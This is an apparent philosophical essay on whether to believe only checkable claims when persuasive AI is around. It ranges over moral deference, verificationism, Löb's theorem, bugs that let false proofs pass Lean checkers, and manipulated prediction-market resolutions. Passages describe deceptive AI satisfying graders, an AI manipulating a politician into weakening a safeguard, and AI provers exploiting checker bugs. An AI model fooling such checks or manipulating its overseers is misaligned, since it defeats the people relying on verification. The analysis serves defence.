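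McGrath argued in earlier papers that without an independent check, people have no more reason to trust their own view on a moral controversy than their opponents'. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, gives two examples of where this could lead. If everyone's moral judgement deserved equal weight, Sherman would have to doubt his support for same-sex marriage, which he thinks most of the world opposes. He would also have to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because most Americans say it is.

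Sherman replies that people can sometimes recognise error without being able to recognise experts. Someone's moral view may depend on false information, a bad argument or a financial interest. McGrath had already accepted that abolitionists could reasonably think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgement. No independent check shows that money distorts moral judgement, but there is plenty of evidence that it distorts judgement on other questions.

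A verification gate can check facts about where a moral belief came from, and these facts can weaken the belief even if they can't establish the opposite one. A persuader could abuse this by exposing the suspicious origins of only one side's beliefs, since such origins can usually be found. The essayist Wei Dai, for example, thinks morality is largely a status game that people are reluctant to admit they are playing.

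Forethought describes another way to find experts, which it calls an escalating ladder. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Forethought admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. A deceptive system would only have to produce work that seemed good to its graders.

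### Forecasting one's own considered view

A person's own later judgement might settle a moral forecast when nothing else can. Suppose an AI predicts that Ada will oppose factory farming after a month of reading both sides. She can check this by doing the reading. If the AI made such predictions about many people and most came true, others could rely on its forecasts without doing the reading themselves. Forethought points out that such forecasts would make it easier for AI to discover moral truth, if moral truth is what people would value under certain ideal conditions.

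If moral truth isn't a matter of what people would value, a correct forecast shows only what Ada would come to think. Even if it is, her conclusion may depend on who chose the readings, what order they came in and whom she talked to, so an AI that supplied the readings could make its own forecast come true.

Sometimes there may be no single answer to predict. In a thought experiment from 2025, a pastor asks an AI how it will affect his congregation. The AI says they will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it, and lose it if they don't. Both predictions could be correct, so they don't show on their own what the congregation would believe on reflection.

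Testers could assign people at random to different reading lists, each compiled by a different side. If nearly everyone ended up with the same view, it would be hard to attribute that view to the choice of list. But if 90% of those who read one list came to oppose factory farming, and 20% of those who read the other did, the forecast for Ada would depend mostly on which list she was given. Somebody would then have to decide which conditions count as good reflection, such as whether people should watch films of slaughterhouses, and that is partly a moral question.

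The pastor example led to an exchange about whether a theory could answer such questions. Wei Dai proposed developing a theory of metaphilosophy, which would explain what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. AI systems could use the theory to correct people's mistakes and help them resist manipulation. He hoped that most people would eventually accept such a theory, just as they mostly agree about what counts as good reasoning in mathematics and science. He says in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that this may take at least several decades.

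One reply was that many people would judge the theory by whether it contradicted their existing beliefs, and that the only way to win them over might be persuasion that would work just as well for a false theory. Another reply was that there may be no good theory to find. Dai answered that people might accept the theory before anyone had worked out which of their beliefs it contradicted. If no such theory exists, he said, there would be no agreed way to tell good arguments from bad ones even in the philosophy of mathematics, which he would find very strange. He hoped research would at least explain why.

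Dai's point about timing could help honest people agree on a method before they know whom it favours. It is less reassuring if one party reasons far better than the rest, because that party could work out the consequences early and campaign for whichever theory suited it. Another limit, which also applies to Shulman's rules of good reasoning, is that people could test the theory only on questions whose answers they already agree on.

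### How far facts can carry a moral conclusion

A demonstration can change a moral belief that depends on a fact. McGrath calls moral deference impure when people adopt someone's moral view because that person knows more of the facts, and pure when they adopt it because they think that person has better moral judgement. Her example of pure deference is a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains why pure deference seems odd by comparing it to deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge. The man's deference would not be odd if his wife had worked on a pig farm and he had never seen one. He could then also check what she said about the pigs.

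In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues reported an experiment on whether lame chickens are in pain. They offered lame and healthy birds two kinds of feed, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most. Other researchers can repeat the experiment. The result makes it more likely that lame chickens consciously feel pain, but doesn't prove it, because an unconscious process might produce the same behaviour.

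Suppose someone thinks it 30% likely that lame chickens suffer, and evidence like this raises that to 90%. Whether they conclude that it is wrong to breed birds that often go lame also depends on whether they think a chicken's suffering matters. The table treats these two premises as independent and as the only ones needed.

| Probability that a chicken's suffering matters | Conclusion before the evidence | Conclusion after |
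|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 81% |
| 50% | 15% | 45% |
| 10% | 3% | 9% |

The same experiment turns one person against the practice and barely affects another. A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks that moral progress generally comes from gathering evidence about the world. If so, the strict rule would slow moral progress less than the argument at the start of this section suggests. Slavery is a good test case because few moral beliefs have changed as completely as those about slavery.

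### The case against slavery

British campaigners began organising against the slave trade in 1787. The table shows how their evidence, and some from the United States, would have affected a listener who followed the strict rule and accepted the usual defences of slavery.

| Defence of slavery | Evidence against it | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The slave trade trains sailors for the navy | Thomas Clarkson's figures from crew lists, which showed how many sailors died | The listener gives it up |
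| Conditions on the ships are tolerable | Measurements of the ship *Brookes* and a diagram of more than 450 people packed into it | The listener gives it up |
| Black people can't master science | Benjamin Banneker's almanac for 1792, with astronomical predictions that readers could check | The listener gives it up, if satisfied that the work was Banneker's own |
| Enslaved people are content | Olaudah Equiano's autobiography | The book alone changes nothing, though records of escapes and revolts would |
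| Some people may own others | Moral and religious argument | The listener keeps it |

Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer, sent his almanac to Thomas Jefferson in 1791. Jefferson thanked him, but wrote privately in 1809 that he suspected a neighbour had helped. Although Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people during his life, he wrote in another letter that year that people's talents did not determine their rights, since Isaac Newton's superior mind had not made him the owner of anyone else. By that standard, the almanac was irrelevant to whether slavery was right.

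It is uncertain how many defenders of slavery would have changed their minds if they had accepted all the facts. Sherman discusses an argument by the philosopher Killoren that many of them had the same facts as their opponents, held views that were consistent or could easily have been made so, and still found slavery acceptable. No proof or demonstration would have refuted them. Sherman objects that false beliefs about race were widespread and did a lot to support slavery in the American South. That suggests the rule would have helped the abolitionists there. But Roman slavery did not depend on a theory of race, so refuting such a theory would not have undermined it.

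Evidence about slave owners' profits would have been a reason to discount their moral views. It would have had less effect on the many people who accepted slavery without owning anyone and had grown up thinking it was normal.

People who adopt the strict rule largely keep the basic moral beliefs they already hold, except those that an impossibility theorem or evidence of bias can weaken. If everyone had adopted it in 1700, defenders of slavery would have lost many of their factual arguments over the next century, but most people who believed that one person may own another would probably have kept believing it. No persuader could convince people that slavery is acceptable if everyone adopted the rule today.

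### How much the loss matters

Non-cognitivists hold that "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval. On this view, people who never acquire a new basic moral belief aren't missing any truths. But non-cognitivists should still worry about how the rule treats attitudes. If it covers only beliefs, a persuader could change what someone cares about without giving them anything to check. If it also covers attitudes, people who follow it could hardly ever come to care about anything new.

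Many realists treat moral intuitions as data. On this view, the strong sense that it is wrong to torture a child for fun is like an observation that a moral theory has to fit. Any usable version of the rule exempts most of what people observe for themselves, so counting intuitions as observations would let basic moral beliefs change. It would also give persuaders a way to influence those beliefs, by choosing which cases people think about and in what order. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. This counts against the defence that philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, which Rini examines in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys the wider evidence and finds it unclear whether any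 of the usual defences of moral judgement succeed.

A listener could accept only intuitions that stay the same when the cases are reworded, reordered or considered again on another day. This test would exclude many intuitions that a persuader had just produced, but a slave owner's lifelong sense that slavery was natural would have passed it.

Other people would accept slow moral change to avoid manipulated change. They can argue that a society that misses a moral truth may still find it later, whereas a persuader who changes people's values can also remove their wish to change them back. McGrath's account of how American attitudes to same-sex couples changed in the 1990s shows what they might give up. Well-liked public figures came out as gay, and many people concluded that there was nothing wrong with being gay. Some of this change came from observation, which the rule allows, but some may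 have come from affection for celebrities, which a persuader could also exploit.

The people who choose to wait are often not the ones who suffer from the delay. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people in the United States, and they spent another year in slavery for every year that free citizens waited for a better argument.

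## Whether the rule can justify itself

"Change beliefs only on checkable claims" is advice about how to think, and no proof, forecasting record or repeatable demonstration has settled whether to follow it. Someone who already followed the strict rule could not let the case for it change their opinion of it. Philosophers in Vienna faced a similar problem in the 1930s, and some of their answers also work for this kind of rule.

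### The verification principle

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists, led by Moritz Schlick, who met from the early 1920s. They held that a sentence can be true or false only if it belongs to logic or mathematics, or if observations could count for or against it. They called all other sentences meaningless, though they accepted that these might express feelings. This standard became known as the verification principle, and its supporters as logical positivists.

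Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) brought the principle to English readers. He called a metaphysician's remark about the evolution of "the Absolute", a supposed ultimate reality, meaningless because he could think of no observation that would settle it. He required only that a sentence, together with some other premises, imply an observation that those premises don't imply alone. He didn't demand conclusive verification, because no finite number of observations can establish a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous".

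This test excludes nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains. Take "the Absolute is evolving" and add the premise "if the Absolute is evolving, this kettle will boil". Together they imply that the kettle will boil, which the added premise doesn't imply alone. In the 1946 edition, Ayer required the added premises to be true by definition or testable themselves. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church got round this with a premise of the following form:

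Either it is not raining and the kettle is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not evolving.

One version of the rule counts a sentence as testable if, together with observations or other testable sentences, it implies an observation that they don't imply without it. The sentence "either it is not raining and the kettle is on, or the door is open and the Absolute is not evolving" passes, because together with "it is raining" it implies that the door is open. Together with "the Absolute is evolving", the same sentence implies that the kettle is on, so "the Absolute is evolving" counts as testable too. A similar argument shows that, for any other sentence, either it or its negation is testable.

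A persuader could exploit a verification gate that accepts a theory whenever the theory and some extra assumptions together make a correct prediction. They could simply choose assumptions that guarantee one. For example, someone who claims that the Absolute is evolving can add the assumption that if it is, the kettle will boil. But the kettle is just as likely to boil if the Absolute isn't evolving, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the boiling is no evidence for the theory.

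### Carnap's reply

Critics soon asked whether the verification principle passes its own test. It isn't a truth of logic. As a claim about how people use the word "meaning", it seems to be false, since many people call metaphysics meaningful. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who influenced the Circle, had accepted that his own philosophical propositions were nonsense, and that readers should discard them like a ladder they have climbed. Ayer (1959), in *Logical Positivism*, replies that a nonsensical principle states nothing, so nobody can also call it true.

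Carnap's *Testability and Meaning* (1937) gives a better answer. It separates questions about an existing language, which have true or false answers, from questions about how to build a new one, which call for a decision. The Circle used to say that "This stone is now thinking about Vienna" was meaningless. Carnap now preferred a scientific language in which the sentence was meaningful but false. He thought the old view was an acceptable decision about language that had been mistakenly presented as a discovery.

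Carnap treated the verification principle as a proposal too. He described four versions and thought the most lenient was enough, because it excluded metaphysics but let scientists state general laws. He objected to the stricter versions only on practical grounds, such as their inconvenience for science.

A rule offered as a proposal can't be false, so it can't refute itself. In *Carnap's Response to the Charge that Verificationism is Self-Undermining*, Surovell (2013) argues that Carnap's underlying reason for proposing the rule was a preference for languages useful to scientists, and that a preference need not apply to itself.

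According to Uebel's *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (2019), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody can use a fixed list of methods to show that only those methods make a belief rational. Putnam added that the positivists still had to argue for their proposal, and that their arguments were bound to fail. Uebel replies that someone can argue for a proposal by showing that it is useful, and that Carnap never needed to claim that every other way of thinking was irrational.

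Carnap's reply works for a verification gate too, if its supporters present the gate as a policy. They contradict themselves only if they also claim that nobody can reasonably believe anything without a certificate. But anyone deciding whether to adopt the policy still needs some reason to think it will help.

### How a rule for belief differs from a theory of meaning

The verification principle is about which sentences can be true or false, whereas a verification gate is about when to change a belief. The gate is more lenient in one way, because an uncheckable claim can fail it and still be true. It is stricter in another, because it requires that the check be done, while the Vienna positivists required only that a check be possible. Ayer's example was the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could go there in 1936, but he knew what observations would settle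 the question, so the claim was meaningful. People following a strict gate would not have changed their beliefs about those mountains until at least 1959, when a Soviet probe first photographed the far side.

Uebel discusses most of the objections in this table as objections to the verification principle.

| Objection | Does it apply to a verification gate? |
|---|---|
| The principle fails its own test | Partly. The gate isn't meaningless by its own standard, but someone already following it may be unable to accept the case for it |
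| People have to understand a sentence before they can test it | No. The gate assumes that the listener already understands the claim |
| Nobody has found a definition of "testable" that excludes metaphysics but keeps science | Partly. A gate can name particular checks, but somebody still has to decide what a pass establishes |
| Strict versions exclude scientific laws | Yes, if the gate accepts only proof. A gate that accepts experiments can let belief in a law rise without reaching certainty |
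| Observations test groups of claims together | Yes. After a failed forecast, a persuader can blame an assumption and keep the theory |

### The regress of verifiers

Suppose the politician whose AI accused an adviser of disloyalty pays an outside analyst to check the AI's evidence. The analyst's approval is useful only if the politician has reason to trust the analyst. A professional body might recommend the analyst, but then the politician needs a reason to trust that body. The chain of recommendations must go on forever, return to somebody already in it, or end with somebody the politician trusts without a recommendation.

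If the gate applied to every belief, including beliefs about verifiers, nobody could accept a first certificate. Any usable gate therefore has to start from things people already trust, such as their eyesight, simple arithmetic and a few colleagues. Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, compared knowledge to a boat that sailors have to repair at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't replace all the planks at once. The politician can likewise trust their own ability to recognise an error while testing the analyst with a report that contains a planted one.

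Something can also be reliable before anyone has checked it. A smoke alarm can work even if its owner has never tested it. But the owner needs a reason to choose that alarm over others, especially if a known arsonist recommended it.

The regress doesn't give the politician a reason to trust the AI instead of the analyst. The AI might argue that it does, and could truthfully point out that the politician has no complete justification for trusting the analyst. But that gap is no evidence that the AI is honest.

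### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems establish

Many formal systems can't end the regress by proving themselves reliable. A second theorem in Gödel's 1931 paper on unprovable truths shows this for consistency, which means never proving both a statement and its negation. If a system is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and has axioms that a computer could list, it can't prove the statement that expresses its own consistency.

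Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring anyway, because under the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. In fact, by Gödel's theorem, any system of this kind that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent.

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. Suppose someone wants to trust a system about a single claim P, and asks it to prove "if this system can prove P, then P is true". Löb showed that the system can do this only if it can already prove P. His proof uses a sentence L, built by Gödel's methods, which means "if this system can prove L, then P is true".

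1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that it can prove L, by going through that proof step by step. These two results together give P. So if the system can prove L, it can prove P.
2. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. Combining it with what the person asked for, it concludes that if it can prove L, then P is true.
3. That conclusion is L, so the system has now proved L.
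4. By step 1, it can prove P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is Löb's theorem applied to the statement "0 = 1". A system that proves "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" has in effect proved its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can also prove that 0 = 1.

Someone who believes only what one system proves can accept its theorems one at a time, but can't get a proof that everything the system proves is true. This also affects any plan to hand decisions to a successor. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem for an AI that acts only on proofs and tries to build another AI with the same axioms. The first AI can't prove in general that what its successor proves will be true.

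Neither theorem is a reason to doubt arithmetic. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a system is consistent by working in a different one. Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic in 1936, though he used a principle that goes beyond the usual axioms. There can also be evidence other than proof. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and many find the axioms plausible in themselves. A rule that accepts only formal proof excludes this evidence, but one that accepts track records allows at least the century of use.

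A formal proof that a checking program is sound, such as the one for Breitner's con-leche, is useful because it can rule out programming errors. But that proof also relies on axioms, which people have to trust for some reason other than the proof itself.

### Clifford's duty and James's reply

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford argues that people have a moral duty to believe carefully. He describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself out of his doubts, sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford thinks the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence, and adds that people who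 are too busy to study the evidence should not form a belief.

One of Clifford's reasons is that credulous people encourage others to deceive. Suppose a fraudulent message costs £1 to send and makes £50 from each person who believes it. The fraud is profitable only if more than 2% of recipients believe it. If people become more careful and the share who believe it falls from 3% to 1%, the fraudster gives up, which also protects the careless. But if AI cuts the cost of a message to a penny, the fraud is profitable as long as more than 0.02% believe it. Other people's caution then gives the careless much less protection.

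Clifford's rule is less strict than a verification gate, because evidence can be sufficient without a certificate. He thinks people often have a duty to act on a probability before they are entitled to believe, partly because acting can produce more evidence. But his rule also has trouble meeting its own standard. He warns that a credulous society would sink back into savagery, but he supports this with examples and an appeal to conscience, and it is doubtful that these are sufficient evidence.

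The philosopher and psychologist William James replied in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* that people may believe without sufficient evidence when the choice is important and unavoidable, both options seem credible to them, and evidence can't settle the question. He was mainly defending religious faith, but he also used the example of friendship. Someone who waits for proof that another person likes them may never make a friend, whereas trusting first may help the friendship begin.

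James also pointed out that finding truth and avoiding error are different aims. He thought that people who put avoiding error first, as Clifford did, were following their own fear of being fooled. This makes Clifford's rule like Carnap's proposal, since both depend partly on what people want from their beliefs.

The threat of skilled persuaders supports Clifford's position over James's when the claim comes from someone who could gain by deceiving. James's conditions are easy to fake, because a persuader can repeat an idea until it seems credible, exaggerate its importance, invent a deadline and hide the evidence that would settle the matter. James meant to cover only questions that evidence can't settle, but a listener may not be able to tell these from questions on which someone has hidden the evidence.

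James's case is stronger when believing something helps make it true and the listener has long experience of the person asking to be believed. A patient whose old friend offers to look after the children has little to fear from persuasion, and might damage the friendship by demanding proof. Clifford's advice to act without believing would help a patient who needs antibiotics before the diagnosis is certain. It works less well with a friend, who may notice that the patient is only pretending to trust them.

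### Testing the rule as a policy

Part of the case for a verification gate could itself pass the gate, if the gate accepts repeatable demonstrations. Other researchers can repeat Jones and colleagues' experiments, in which AI was nearly as persuasive when it argued for falsehoods as when it argued for truths. But even if convincing arguments are weak evidence, it doesn't follow that people should adopt a strict gate.

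Supporters could reply that the rule is a policy, so people can predict its results and score the predictions. For example, researchers could randomly assign 2,000 people to follow the rule or not, expose both groups to the same persuaders for a year, and then test what they believe. This fits Carnap's view that choosing a rule is a decision, but the consequences of that choice are a matter of fact. The reply has some force because the trial could produce evidence against the rule. This makes the trial more informative than a system's proof of its own consistency, which an inconsistent system could also provide.

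However, the trial could score only questions that somebody can settle. It would miss the truths that people rejected because nobody could check them, and losing those truths may be the gate's greatest drawback. Researchers could reduce this problem by using claims that they know to be true or false but that participants can't check during the trial. They would still learn nothing about how the gate affects beliefs on moral questions that nobody can settle.

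Somebody also has to decide how bad it is to miss a truth compared with accepting a falsehood. Suppose people who don't follow the rule accept 80% of true claims and 70% of false ones, while people who follow it accept 30% of true claims and no false ones. The table shows the results for 100 claims.

| False claims among the 100 | Falsehoods accepted without the gate | Truths missed without the gate | Truths missed with the gate | The gate does better if missing a truth is less than |
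|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 18 | 63 | 0.16 times as bad as accepting a falsehood |
| 50 | 35 | 10 | 35 | 1.4 times as bad |
| 90 | 63 | 2 | 7 | 12.6 times as bad |

Two people could accept the same results in the middle row and still disagree about whether to adopt the gate. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would adopt it, and someone who thinks missing a truth is twice as bad as the other error would not. A forecaster with an excellent record could predict the results but could not determine which person has the better priorities.

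### Adopting the rule and changing it later

People therefore have to base their decision to adopt the gate partly on a judgement that would not pass it. They can consistently use their old standards to decide to follow new ones. The US Constitution began in a similar way. It could take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although its own rules would have required ten to approve an amendment.

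The same difficulty arises whenever somebody wants to change the rule. Suppose the politician adopts a gate and then ignores an accurate flood warning because it came without a certificate. The AI argues for an exception for emergencies, using a sensible argument and a striking example much like those that led the politician to adopt the gate. If every change has to pass the gate, the politician may never be able to correct the mistake, but if a good argument is enough, the AI can talk the politician into an exception and then use it to get a false claim accepted.

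A compromise is to make exceptions difficult but possible. The politician could require approval from people the AI has never spoken to, and let each exception expire unless a trial supports it. They could also wait a month before using a new exception, and refuse to apply it to any claim already made. The AI could still wait out the month, but it could not invent an emergency and win an exception the same day.

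## Attacks on the verifiers

Without a check, a persuader has to win each argument separately. If a listener relies on a check to decide what to believe, a persuader who can defeat it can plant any belief it covers. Suppose finding a flaw in the check costs $1 million, and each false belief earns the persuader $10,000. The search is profitable only if the persuader can use the flaw more than 100 times. A check therefore becomes a more attractive target as more people rely on it.

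Proof checkers are an extreme case, since anyone who can make one accept 0 = 1 can make it accept any statement. The politician whose AI accused an adviser faces a milder version of the problem. If one outside analyst's approval settles every question in the office, the AI has a strong reason to deceive or discredit that analyst.

### A disproof that fooled two proof checkers

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. By July 2026, extensive computer searches had found no exception.

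On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one, but only if a hostile program ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already bypass the kernel's checks more directly. The recommended method for checking proofs from untrusted sources was safe.

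Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that could also get past the recommended method. The official kernel accepted it without any extra axioms. So did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator explains that the official kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, which the disproof exploited by putting a particular expression there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the flawed part of the kernel's design.

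The developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day. The bug in nanoda had already been public for about a week, and nanoda's latest version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of that bug. Bug reports help attackers as well as users, so a listener who is slow to update a checker may be using one whose weaknesses are public. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore urges people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

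De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs. This is true, but one person with an AI system found a proof that exploited both. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura as saying at the time, "This is going to keep happening."

### Other flaws, inside the kernel and outside it

For many years, people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through Lean. Breitner describes a short spike in such discoveries in 2026, in Lean and other proof assistants, as AI models became good at finding these bugs. In March, Stérin reported in *In search of falsehood* that work with Claude had uncovered seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura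 reports that nanoda, an outside checker, caught all of these. The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that some of the kernel bugs fixed at that time could also defeat the recommended method unless people ran an outside checker.

Attackers can also exploit the software around a kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a few lines of code, published in September, that made Lean show a tick beside Fermat's Last Theorem. The code used a routine that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, the routine returned nothing according to Lean's logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The false proof used both results to derive a contradiction.

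The security company found this flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and completed it within five days. The kernel was sound, and the trick showed up in Lean's list of axioms, because a proof that relies on running compiled code uses an extra axiom. A reader who looked only for the tick, without checking that list, would have missed it.

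Some misleading certificates rely on the formalization gap rather than on a bug. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a distorted version of Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns sums of two primes, and six kernels accepted its proof. A seventh would not have helped, because the proof was valid and only the statement was misleading. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, find that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish its own theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

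It is unclear how often AI systems will exploit such flaws on their own initiative. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But a system can benefit from a bug without trying to cheat. In May 2025, Lean users discussed an AI prover from DeepSeek that had benefited from one. Rute (2025) suggested that the model may have mistaken the faulty step for a legitimate one. Training that rewards every accepted proof will reinforce such steps along with valid ones.

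### More checkers or a smaller kernel

Designers of proof assistants disagree about the best defence. In *Who Watches the Provers?*, a March 2026 essay, de Moura argues for many independent checkers, which are possible in Lean because it can store a whole proof as a certificate.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues for putting less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for some complicated kinds of definition, and the Collatz disproof exploited a mistake in one of them. Isabelle, the proof assistant that Paulson helped create, constructs such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. A programming mistake in that construction may stop some proofs from working, but it can't create a false theorem. Paulson admits that building everything this way is laborious.

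He also regards stored proofs as a burden, like towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. In his post of 30 July he wrote that he knew of no independent checker that had ever caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura had given an example from 2022, and two days after Paulson's post he reported the new batch of bugs that nanoda caught.

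A listener can use both a small kernel, which leaves less room for bugs, and a second checker, which limits the harm from those that remain. Neither defence is perfect. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and that another could turn up tomorrow.

A third defence is to prove that the checker is correct. By October 2026, Lean came with four additional checkers, as de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, Breitner's con-leche, has a soundness proof that covers its checking method, but a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still let a false proof through. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would probably pass both versions only if two unrelated compilers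 had the same weakness.

Who wrote the checkers also matters. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and mathematicians later used con-leche to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped find. This isn't evidence of deceit, and checkers written by other people also accepted the proof. But a listener who suspects a particular AI should use at least one checker that the AI did not help write.

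Running several checkers may also become impractical. One Lean project already has over 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of outside checking does not scale to projects of this size. Until his team finds a better method, the largest proofs may get the fewest independent checks.

### Two checkers and one attacker

Suppose each of two checkers passes every true claim and 1% of false ones. If their failures are independent, only 0.01% of false claims pass both. Their failures overlap if an attacker builds proofs that fool both checkers.

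| Share of each checker's failures that come from the attacker | False claims that pass both | Likelihood ratio of passing both | A 1% belief rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 925 | 90% |
| All | 1% | 100 | 50% |

In the middle row, the attacker's claims, which pass both checkers, make up 0.1% of all false claims, and another 0.008% pass both by coincidence. The attacker causes a tenth of each checker's failures but over 90% of the cases where both fail. In the bottom row, the second checker catches nothing that the first misses.

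Testing checkers on ordinary mistakes therefore shows little about how they will perform against someone trying to fool them. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly distinguishes between honest proof attempts, which need protection only from accidental errors, and attempts to mislead.

Attackers can also download Lean's checkers for free, test false proofs in private and submit only one that passes. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of fooling a checker, an attacker would have a 99% chance of success within 459 attempts. Fooling two independent checkers with the same proof would take about 46,000 attempts for the same chance of success, which would cost £460 at a penny each. Real attempts are not independent, since a checker with no usable flaw rejects all of them, so security against a patient attacker depends on whether there is a flaw they can find.

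A listener can make it harder to rehearse an attack by choosing the second checker at random after receiving the proof. Freivalds's test also requires the random choice to come after the claim. Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. If the listener picks one of these at random, an attacker has to fool most of them to be confident of success. But many of them may share ideas or code, as lean4lean did with the official kernel.

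The risk of a successful attack limits how much evidence a pass can provide, however carefully the listener chooses a checker. If one false claim in 1,000 comes with a proof that fools every checker the listener might use, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 1,000, even if the checkers never fail otherwise.

### Disputes over what happened

A forecasting record is only as reliable as the decisions about which forecasts came true. People with money at stake have tried to influence those decisions in prediction markets, where traders bet on future events.

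On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and others can challenge the proposal. After repeated challenges, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, and those who have committed more tokens get more votes. The system rewards voters who side with the majority and fines those who don't. If the facts are clear, voters expect one another to vote for the truth, so it pays to vote for it too. If the facts are unclear, or one holder has very many tokens, it pays to guess how the others will vote.

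In March 2025, a Polymarket market had about $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The token holders who voted on the outcome settled it as "yes", although Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Press reports said one holder had cast five million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket said the result went against its clarification of the rules, but it gave no refunds.

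Other disputes came from the wording of the question. In July 2025, voters had to decide whether a jacket that President Zelensky wore to a NATO summit was a suit. More than $200 million had been bet on the market. They settled on "no", although many news outlets had called it one. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the contract required. The formalization gap in mathematics is a similar problem, but a mathematician can usually make a definition more precise before anyone attempts a proof, whereas traders often discover an ambiguity only after the event.

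Some markets avoid a vote by naming an official source, which then becomes the target. In November 2025, traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th, as shown on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War. Around the time the market settled, the map briefly showed a Russian advance at the junction that decided the bet. The institute later said someone had made an unauthorised edit. In April 2026, France's weather service complained to the police about suspected tampering with a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, after sudden jumps in its readings. Polymarket used those readings to settle bets on the temperature in Paris.

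Reporters can become targets too. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. The rules of a betting market worth more than $14 million did not count an intercepted missile as a strike. People who had bet against a strike pressed him to write that only fragments of an interceptor had landed, and some threatened to kill him. He refused and published an account of the threats.

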